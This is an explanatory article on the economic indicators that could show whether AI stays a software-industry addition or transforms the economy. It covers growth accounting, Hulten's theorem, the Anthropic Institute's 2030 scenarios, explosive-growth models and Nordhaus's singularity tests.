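# How to tell whether AI is adding to software markets or transforming the economy: the economic indicators

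## Two possible paths and how economists measure them

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a large business within a few years of OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists disagree about where that growth leads. AI may remain a fast-growing addition to the software industry, with benefits that spread to other businesses over time, or it may reorganise how the whole economy produces and who receives the income. Economic indicators are statistics, such as output per hour worked or the interest rate, that help people judge which is happening.

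On the first path, gradual diffusion, AI spreads through firms over years and raises output without a break in long-run growth trends. An insurer settles claims in fewer hours, a hospital spends less on paperwork, and each change adds a little to what the economy can produce. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the American think tank EIG, considers a lasting rise in US productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year. After a decade, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) per person would be 7 per cent higher than otherwise. That gain would be large, but the United States had a comparable boom between 1995 and 2004.

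The second path is transformative change, meaning an AI-driven change in the economy at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The idea goes back to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, point out that the definition is based on the scale and speed of the change and doesn't specify what the machines can technically do. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes one way this could happen, in which intelligent machines multiply and improve themselves, so output stops depending on the supply of human labour.

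Such a change would break two patterns that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957. In industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant long-run rate, and workers receive a roughly constant share of income. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that machines that can replace labour throughout production would sharply raise growth and sharply lower workers' share of income. Gradual diffusion leaves both patterns more or less intact.

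Explosive growth is a narrower idea because it refers only to a growth rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined it as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in world output. By comparison, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 per cent, in five at 15 per cent, and in under three at 30 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition by requiring world output to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from a crash, when output could jump by 30 per cent just by regaining what it had lost.

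### How large and how sudden

The definition of transformative change combines how large the change eventually is with how suddenly it comes, two questions that people often treat as one.

Britain's Industrial Revolution was large but gradual. According to figures collected in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), British output grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1780 to 1831 and by 2.4 per cent a year from 1831 to 1873. Neither rate would look remarkable today, but over 93 years they compound to a sixfold rise, part of which came from population growth. The effect of steam power was slower still. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1800, and that its contribution peaked at 0.38 points between 1850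 and 1870, more than eighty years after Watt's patent.

Economists class steam as a general purpose technology, meaning one that raises productivity across the economy, whereas better bread ovens help only bakers (Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives three criteria for a general purpose technology: firms adopt it widely, it leads to further inventions and reorganisation, and it keeps improving. The electric dynamo meets all three. The light bulb raised output permanently by making it easier to work in the dark, but the extra growth stopped once every workshop had one. A third kind of invention, such as the microscope, makes research itself more efficient and so can raise growth for longer. Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they expect firms to need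 a long time to absorb it.

Productivity gains usually come long after a new technology arrives. Sytsma (2025) recounts in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s. Early buyers had replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. The gains came when owners rearranged their factories to take advantage of motors that could be placed anywhere.

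The American computer boom was sudden but small compared with the Industrial Revolution. Crafts reproduces estimates that output per hour grew by 1.54 per cent a year in 1991–95 and by 2.43 per cent in 1996–2001. Investment in information technology and faster progress in producing it account for the whole increase.

No leading economy has been through a change that was both large and sudden, so the example has to come from a model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which US growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030 and the workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. In its modest scenario the change is small and gradual, with GDP in 2030 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI.

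Some of the disagreement is about the speed of AI's effects rather than their size. Narayanan also expects AI to have transformative effects, and differs from people who foresee an upheaval by 2030 largely on timing. A few years of data may not show how large the effects will eventually be, because if AI followed the same course as steam, its effects would look negligible for the first decades and still end up enormous.

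### Accounting for growth

Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked (or per worker, in some sources). It can rise because workers are more skilled or because each has more equipment (capital deepening). The remaining growth is in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Better methods and new technology should raise TFP.

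The income from production goes partly to workers, as the labour share, and the rest goes to the owners of buildings, machines, software and other assets, as the capital share. These shares serve as weights in growth accounting, the standard way of tracing growth to its sources:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

The reasoning behind the weights is that, in competitive markets, an input earns roughly what it adds. If capital earns 40 per cent of income, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.4 per cent. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes such accounts jointly with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The latest figures, from BEA (2026), run to 2024:

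| Percentage points a year | 1997–2024 | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2.33 | 2.28 | 2.68 |
| From capital | 1.10 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| From labour | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| From TFP | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The last column shows why GDP growth alone can be misleading. Growth sped up just as generative AI arrived, but the extra growth came from more labour, and TFP growth slowed slightly.

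Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it by subtraction, and any error in measuring output, hours or equipment becomes an error in TFP. Measured TFP in US construction has been falling since 1997, and economists still disagree about whether builders have become less efficient or the statistics are poor.

The formula also explains why the labour share matters so much for telling the paths apart. Suppose the amount of labour is fixed and capital grows as fast as output. Then the equation reduces to:

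output growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − capital share)

TFP growth of 0.65 per cent produces output growth of about 1 per cent a year when the capital share is one third, and 13 per cent when it is 95 per cent. Trammell and Korinek apply this relation to an economy in which machines can do all the work and the remaining 5 per cent of income goes to land. Automation then raises long-run growth more than tenfold without any speed-up in TFP. This result depends on the assumption that machines can replace labour so completely, which the growth formula cannot establish.

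*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a threshold for TFP itself. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the threshold is TFP growth of at least three to five times its historical average, or about 2 to 3 per cent a year based on the US average since 1997. TFP growth at that rate would be extraordinary, but economic growth would still be far from explosive unless the capital share also rose.

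### Why gains confined to software are bounded

Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, links progress in one industry to progress in the whole economy:

economy-wide productivity gain ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × industry's productivity gain

The blog post *AI and productivity* (2025) explains that the weight uses sales because a more productive industry also supplies its customers with more inputs, so part of its gain appears in their output. For the same reason, the weights of all industries add up to more than one. In an economy where a miller sells flour for 60 to a baker, who sells bread for 100, GDP is 100, since only the bread reaches consumers, but sales total 160. If both become 10 per cent more productive, the economy's output grows by about 16 per cent, because the baker has more sacks of flour and gets more bread from each one.

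Suppose a software industry has sales equal to 3 per cent of GDP, and AI makes it 50 per cent more productive over five years. The economy's productivity would rise by 1.5 per cent (3 per cent of 50 per cent), or about 0.3 percentage points a year. That would be a respectable addition to average US TFP growth of 0.65 per cent, but far short of a second Industrial Revolution. Doubling the industry's gain would raise the addition to only about 0.6 points a year.

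Those 0.6 points probably overstate the industry's contribution, because the theorem is exact only for small changes. When a product becomes much cheaper and customers do not buy proportionately more of it, its share of spending shrinks, and so does its weight in the calculation. The rest of the economy, including the tasks AI cannot do, then limits the total gain.

US data fit this arithmetic. According to BEA, computer and electronics makers accounted for over a quarter of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2024, with only about 1.5 per cent of the economy's value added. Although few industries have improved so fast, their contribution was only 0.17 percentage points a year. The three industries closest to software (publishing, which includes software; data processing and internet services; and computer systems design) together added about 0.15 points a year.

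The gain to the economy depends on how much of it AI affects. *AI and productivity* examines a calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, who suppose that AI makes knowledge workers 30 per cent more productive. Knowledge work accounts for about 60 per cent of value added, so the economy gains 18 per cent. The assumed gain per worker is smaller than in the software example, but the result is twelve times larger because the weight is 60 per cent instead of 3. Whether its effect stays confined to software therefore depends mostly on what happens in the industries that buy AI. If a bank or a hospital gets more done with AI, the gain is weighted by the share of banking or health care in value added.

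### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator has to read differently on the two paths. Many do not, at least at first. Korinek and colleagues note that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been muted in economy-wide data, and that this fits a modest scenario as well as the opening stage of an extreme one. Almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027. Calm figures in 2026 therefore carry little information, however reassuring they look. (Forecasters express this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is on each path.)

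The measurement also has to come early enough to act on. GDP and productivity are lagging measures because they move only once the change has reached production, and statisticians publish them later still. The BEA accounts for 2024 appeared in April 2026, together with revisions to every earlier year. An opinion article in Gulf Times calls GDP growth a lagging indicator of structural change "at best". Leading measures move sooner because share prices and interest rates respond to what investors expect, and companies have to spend on data centres before they can sell the services those centres will provide. But expectations can be wrong, as they were for many internet companies in the 1990s. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab mostly chose direct measures of economic impact for its own tracker over leading ones, which it considers more speculative.

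The hardest problem is ruling out other explanations. BEA found that nine of the eleven industries that use AI most had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. It does not claim that AI was the cause, and the reason could equally be that firms in fast-improving industries adopt new tools first. The business cycle also makes small changes hard to detect. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek remark that a rise in productivity growth from 2 to 2.4 per cent would be barely noticeable in a single year.

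Weak readings can also have more than one explanation. If a company spends $100 million on a factory, the national accounts record it as investment. If it spends the same sum on building an AI model, redesigning its work and retraining its staff, much of that counts as a running cost, Sytsma explains. Measured productivity can then stagnate or dip while firms prepare for a new technology, and rise later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. GDP also largely misses free digital services and improvements in quality. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expect AI to widen this gap. In their 2024 draft, which came before their threshold for TFP growth, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cautioned that no single indicator will necessarily show a sharp boundary for transformative AI. They proposed tracking a range of measures, from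 computing power and energy use to wages, interest rates and the labour share.

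## Three scenarios for the US economy in 2030

Separate indicators are easier to interpret with a model of how they should move together. Korinek and colleagues built one for the United States, in which a single set of assumptions about AI determines output, wages, unemployment and the labour share up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The economists present three scenarios, not predictions, and assign them no probabilities. Anthropic has a stake in the subject, but the paper lists every assumption, and the company's website lets anyone change the main ones and rerun the model.

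### How the model works

The model represents the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. AI takes on these tasks case by case, so one law firm may review its contracts with AI while another still pays a lawyer to read them.

The tasks combine into output with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which measures how buyers respond when relative prices change. If contract review becomes 10 per cent cheaper and nothing else changes, the economy uses only about 5 per cent more of it, so total spending on contract review falls. With any elasticity below one, plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, so a hospital would still need someone to bathe the patients even if its paperwork were free.

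In all three scenarios, firms use whichever is cheaper, a worker or capital (including software and the computers that run it). When AI helps a worker do a task faster, which economists call augmentation, the worker keeps the task, but when AI does the task alone, the payment for it goes to capital instead of wages, however small the saving. If a clerk used to process a batch of invoices for $100 and an AI system does it for $95, the economy saves $5 and workers lose $100 of pay.

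Capital is slow to expand. In the model, the cost of renting it has to rise by 1 per cent to bring forth 3 per cent more of it, so its owners earn more when AI increases demand for equipment. That extra return comes out of what workers would otherwise gain, because in competitive markets the two together have to equal the productivity gain:

TFP gain ≈ (0.6 × rise in the average wage) + (0.4 × rise in the cost of renting capital)

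In the middle scenario, the TFP gain is about 3 per cent, and the average wage ends up about 2 per cent above the level it would have reached without AI. The wage gain would be 5.5 per cent if capital were unlimited, but a 4.6 per cent rise in the cost of renting capital reduces it.

Displaced workers then have to find new jobs. The model divides workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which have 62 per cent of employment, and all other occupations, such as construction and cleaning, which AI doesn't affect directly. Demand for cognitive workers falls and demand for everyone else rises, but a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, searching for work in the other group is only 17 per cent as effective as searching in one's own. Pay in cognitive jobs closes only half the gap each year to the level that would keep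 everyone employed, so firms lay off the workers they don't want at the going wage.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

The elasticity of 0.5 limits how much the economy gains when some tasks become very cheap. With wages and capital costs held fixed, the paper's price formula becomes:

price of output = (sum over all tasks of: spending share × √relative cost)²

The spending shares are those from before AI. Relative cost is 1 for a task that AI leaves alone and 0 for one that becomes free. If tasks worth a share *s* of spending become free, the price of output falls to (1 − *s*)², and the same incomes buy more:

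output compared with before = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)²

If tasks that make up 5 per cent of spending become free, output therefore rises by about 11 per cent. Half of that gain comes from having those tasks in abundance, and half from moving the people who used to do them to other work. If tasks that make up half of all spending become free, output rises fourfold. At 90 per cent it rises a hundredfold, and at 95 per cent four hundredfold.

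Most of the gain therefore comes when few bottleneck tasks remain. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks weak links and also concludes that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of them. This result depends on the elasticity, and published estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity were one or higher, the formula would make output unlimited as soon as any task became free.

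In the scenarios, AI makes tasks cheaper rather than free. In the extreme one, AI does work worth 18 per cent of spending and cuts its cost by 55 per cent. The formula then gives a 13 per cent rise in output from the same resources, in line with the TFP gain in the paper. GDP rises by more, 32 per cent, because investment also makes the capital stock 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI.

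### The assumptions and the results

The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how often it replaces the worker:

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (% of all work, weighted by wages) | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Cases of that work in which people use AI (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Resulting share of all work involving AI (%) | 4 | 12 | 30 |
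| Productivity gain on that work (%) | 35 | 57 | 123 |
| AI use that replaces the worker (%) | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New tasks for workers per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search in the other group (%) | 17 | 8 | 4 |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 per cent of work and people used it in 10 per cent of those cases. The 14 per cent comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work, and the 10 per cent is a judgement based on Census Bureau surveys of firms. The 2030 figures are assumptions, though a few have precedents. The assumption of one new task for every two automated roughly matches the US record for 1987–2017, whereas between 1947 and 1987 new tasks roughly kept pace with automation. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks and, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future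 look like?*, would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path (%) | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth over the previous year (%) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP growth over the previous year (%) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Labour share (% of income) | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
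| Cognitive wages against the no-AI path (%) | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages against the no-AI path (%) | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Unemployment, all workers (%) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (%) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |

The modest scenario adds ten months' worth of ordinary growth over four years, which would be hard to detect in any of these measures.

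In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 per cent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. TFP growth of 2.3 per cent would already fall within the range that Brynjolfsson and colleagues set as a threshold for transformative AI. The labour share drops by almost four percentage points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. (The starting point of 60 per cent is a conventional figure. The measure in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) had already fallen to a record-low 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so only the changes are worth comparing.) Unemployment, at 4.6 per cent, would look normal.

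In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because they receive 45 per cent of an economy that is a third larger. Owners of capital receive the whole gain, which raises their income by 81 per cent. Pay also shifts from office workers to manual workers, such as builders, because cheap cognitive work increases the demand for manual work and few extra people are available to do it.

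In the extreme scenario, the average wage depends heavily on how easily capital can expand. When Korinek and colleagues made capital harder to expand, the average wage went from 9.7 per cent above the no-AI path to 9.2 per cent below it. With unlimited capital, it was 30 per cent above. The labour share fell sharply in every case, to between 41 and 49 per cent, so a falling labour share is a more dependable sign of this kind of automation than a falling average wage.

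The split between lower pay and lost jobs is also uncertain. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would fall by 42 per cent and only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, so low unemployment alone would not show that office workers were doing well. If wages hardly adjusted, cognitive pay would stay slightly above what it would have been without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

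### Why the data of 2026 fit every scenario

The scenarios diverge mainly after 2027 because AI use follows an S-shaped curve in each, and all three curves pass through the same point in mid-2026, when AI was involved in 1.4 per cent of work. At the start of 2027, this share is 1.6 per cent in the modest scenario, 2.0 per cent in the substantial scenario and 2.6 per cent in the extreme scenario. A year later it is about 2, 4 and 7 per cent, and by 2030 it reaches 4, 12 and 30 per cent.

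The effect on output is correspondingly small at first. At the start of 2027, TFP under the model's formula is about 0.3 per cent above the no-AI path in the modest scenario and 0.7 per cent above it in the extreme one. The gap between the two scenarios, built up over more than two years, is smaller than an average year of American TFP growth. The productivity and employment figures for 2026 are therefore about equally likely under either scenario.

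Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. But other economic shocks could hide the early signs. The scenarios' assumptions may be better to watch than GDP, because surveys and usage records can show what share of work involves AI and how often it replaces the worker. By early 2028, AI would be involved in more than three times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one.

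### What 10,980 adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also had the polling firm Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, whether it will work alone, how much time it saves and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. Fifty-two per cent of respondents expect that by 2030 AI will be able to run a small online business with no employees, and 39 per cent expect it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40 per cent think it never will.

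The economists turned each person's answers into assumptions and ran the model on them. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 per cent. According to Anthropic, around 10 per cent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario. The respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and the calculation covers only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030.

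It also depends on how the survey measured AI's abilities. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight listed tasks by 2030, which the economists converted to 71 per cent of cognitive work. But when people in cognitive jobs estimated how much of their own working time AI could take over, the median answer was 27 per cent. If that held for all cognitive workers, AI could take over about 17 per cent of all work, less than even the modest scenario assumes.

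### A tenfold gap from one formula

Two papers from 2024 show how much the answer depends on the inputs. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel arrived at 0.68 points with the same formula, which applies Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries:

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share

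MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

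Exposure, the share of the economy AI can reach, matters most. Using Aghion and Bunel's figure of 60 per cent in Acemoglu's calculation triples his ten-year gain to 2 per cent. Also using their share of exposed work that firms will find profitable to automate raises it to 4.3 per cent. These two shares therefore account for most of the gap. The saving on each task, which most experiments with AI at work try to measure, contributes much less.

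The MIT Stone Center puts the Anthropic Institute's scenarios at 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points on the same yearly basis. The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and Aghion and Bunel's estimate is above the substantial scenario, although the scenarios cover six years and the 2024 papers cover ten. In all of these calculations, AI makes existing work cheaper by a given amount and does not speed up its own development.

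### When automated research makes growth explode

Models of explosive growth do allow for that kind of feedback. *Explosive growth from AI automation* sets out the simplest argument, which starts from standard theories in which research drives growth. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much, and they also produce more ideas, so doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. This doesn't make growth explode today because firms can't produce more workers the way they produce more machines. If AI could flexibly replace workers, firms could reinvest their output in more AI labour, and each doubling of the economy would take less time than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument relatively strong because the same theories account fairly well for growth before industrialisation and for the steady rates since, but they acknowledge that good evidence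 for choosing between growth theories is hard to get.

New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when automation can overcome this. Progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning the model's growth rate heads to infinity.

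A similar loop can run inside a single company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the AI better still. One firm can do this without noticeably raising the price of chips, so AI could improve faster and faster before GDP changes much. AI developers' revenue and data-centre spending may therefore be better indicators of this loop than productivity statistics.

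The Anthropic Institute's model can't produce an explosion of this kind, even though Korinek is an author of both papers. Research spending in the model rises in proportion to GDP, so an economy a third larger spends a third more on research. In the extreme scenario this raises the growth of ideas only from 1.67 to 2.02 per cent a year, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6 per cent above its no-AI level. New ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI, whose progress the economists set by assumption. The gains are also limited, because even if all cognitive work became free, the bottleneck formula would give only about 2.6 times the output before any extra investment. Growth reaches 15 per cent in 2030 because AI is spreading quickly through that work, and nothing in the model would sustain that rate indefinitely. Anthropic reports that more than one outside reviewer thought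 the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

Models with stronger feedback from investment can produce higher growth from similar amounts of automation. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth in GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, exceeds 20 per cent a year once AI has automated about 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year once it has automated 50 to 70 per cent.

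Bottlenecks can delay an explosion in growth for decades, even when AI automates research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that American private business would have lost 87 per cent of its TFP growth since 1950 if no more tasks had been automated after that year. In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These dates are shaky because the historical estimates rest partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in which years, a step the economists themselves call heroic.

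Davidson and colleagues also considered bottlenecks and found that they don't prevent an explosion if AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough. So the disagreement is largely about how quickly AI will take over the last tasks that people still do, and there is no direct evidence on that yet. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a separate problem with standard models, which assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. But a million AI researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces and do them at the same time. The article still concludes that automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

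### Robots, computing power and demand

Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because their model leaves out advances in robotics. Capable robots would relieve the physical bottlenecks and raise output further. They would also compete for the jobs that displaced office workers move into, and could wipe out the 34 per cent wage gain that manual workers get in the extreme scenario.

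The model also treats all capital alike, so an office building and a data centre full of AI chips are interchangeable. This is a serious omission if computing power is scarce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that once AI can do every essential task, the bottleneck moves from human labour to the computers and robots that AI needs. The owners of that hardware would then receive a share of income approaching 100 per cent. The model also does not yet link the return to capital to the economy's growth rate, so even before that point the return could rise well above the 8.3 per cent in the extreme scenario (6.5 per cent without AI).

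The model also leaves out demand. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model calculates how much the economy can produce, but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. If nearly one in five cognitive workers lost their jobs, they would spend less, and businesses that AI had barely affected might lay people off too. Leaving out demand can also make the model's growth figures too low. Building data centres creates work for construction firms and equipment makers before AI makes anyone more productive, so strong GDP growth in the next few years might reflect construction more than AI's usefulness.

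The economist Ben Moll is sceptical of double-digit growth in the next decade. Korinek and colleagues used his research on saving to model the supply of capital. Nolan reports a calculation he made with Alex Imas: becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 per cent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the world a hundred times richer than at the start. Moll thinks growth that fast would require five things. Automation would have to spread much faster than it ever has, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and demand would have to absorb the extra output. The world would also have to avoid major AI-related cyber incidents that damaged trust and investment, and AI would have to start improving itself.

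The extreme scenario simply assumes that AI improves and spreads rapidly, and it leaves out weak demand and cyber incidents. Growth still reaches 15 per cent even though, with an elasticity of 0.5, people spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever becomes cheap. On spending, the scenario is therefore closer to Moll than its growth figure suggests.

Moll has also bet against such growth. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, on terms agreed in August 2026 and published in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person grows by at least 15 per cent within one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The bet is fair at those stakes if his side has a one in five chance of winning. In the extreme scenario, it would win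 around the start of 2030.

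## Nordhaus's singularity tests and the Stanford tracker

Moll and MacAskill will learn who has won their bet only once growth has exploded or 2033 has ended. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel Prize in 2018, had looked for earlier signs. He first circulated his paper in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) examined the idea that progress in computing and AI will cross a boundary beyond which growth keeps speeding up. He called this the Singularity and, for practical purposes, dated it to when growth passes 20 per cent a year.

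### Why substitution decides the outcome

Computing had improved fast enough to make the question reasonable. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014. But an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need food and other physical goods. The effect of cheap computing on overall growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace those inputs and goods.

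The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms shift towards an input when it becomes cheaper relative to others. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5 between tasks, so the tasks that AI makes cheaper take up a shrinking share of total spending. Nordhaus also considered values above one. With an elasticity of 1.25, if computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper, firms use about 14 per cent more of it and spend about 3 per cent more on it, relative to other inputs. Computing's share of spending then rises year after year as it keeps improving. With an elasticity below one, its share falls, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference to growth.

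Nordhaus put this into a standard growth model with two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and the like):

output growth = capital share × (growth in the amount of capital + improvement in its quality) + labour share × labour growth

Suppose the amount and quality of capital together grow by 15 per cent a year and the workforce stays the same. Output grows by 6 per cent a year if the capital share is 40 per cent, and by 12 per cent if it is 80 per cent. With an elasticity above one, the capital share keeps rising. The economy also invests part of its output in new capital, so faster output growth makes capital grow faster too. In the end, information capital produces nearly everything, including more information capital, and the growth rate has no upper limit.

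In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the workforce is constant and the quality of capital improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth explodes after about 70 years. It passes 20 per cent a year when the capital share reaches about 80 per cent, a level Nordhaus used to judge how far away a singularity might be. Workers receive a vanishing share of income, but their wages also explode, growing by 200 per cent a year in year 80, because labour is still of some use and each worker has ever more capital to work with. So a falling labour share, rather than falling wages, would be a sign of an approaching singularity.

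Nordhaus thought such a change would differ in kind from steam or electricity, which multiplied what workers could do. Flying an aircraft with one pilot instead of two doubles output per pilot, but if it needs none, the supply of pilots no longer limits output. He argued that sufficiently intelligent machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared, even if people kept inventing new tasks for themselves as they have in the past.

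### Six tests of production and one of demand

Accounts of Nordhaus's paper differ on whether it contains six tests or seven. In the 2017 version, Nordhaus announced five tests of the growth model, added a sixth on errors in measurement, and listed all six in a summary table. Those six concern production, and a separate, earlier test of consumer demand makes seven. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the same six production tests to Nordhaus (2021), the journal version. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader's list of six includes cheaper capital goods and faster wage growth, while another reader counts seven.

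These are the results in the 2017 version, from US data that mostly end in 2014 or 2015:

| Test | Result | Time until 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Negative | – |
| Capital share rising | Positive | About 100 years |
| Capital-to-output ratio rising ever faster | Negative | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive | Over 100 years |
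| TFP growth speeding up outside information technology, a sign of mismeasurement | Negative | – |
| Consumers spending a growing share on fast-improving goods | Negative | – |

The elasticity matters most in the model and is the hardest to estimate. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.7 to about 1.25. For US business between 1948 and 2014, Nordhaus estimated it at 1.08 assuming technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 assuming it steadily favoured one of them. A singularity would eventually be possible at 1.08 but not at 0.66. For information-processing equipment alone, he calculated an elasticity of 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 since 2000. We can't infer from these figures how easily AI can replace labour, because the elasticity can change as technology does.

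The productivity test had a clearer result. TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s and then slowed, averaging about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014. Nordhaus noted that even an acceleration would not have been conclusive, because many things besides information technology can raise productivity.

The capital share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000. Nordhaus calculated that at the faster pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. The record-low labour share of 2026 leaves about 47 per cent of income for capital, which would take another 70 years to reach 80 per cent at the same pace, so the date is not much closer. Nordhaus also warned that his measure included depreciation, mineral royalties and some of what self-employed people earn from their own work, so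 the rise may have had causes other than better computers.

Information capital had grown as a share of all capital, mainly because of intellectual property such as software and research, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen. Information capital was still too small a part of the total to affect the capital-to-output ratio, which had fallen gradually since 1960.

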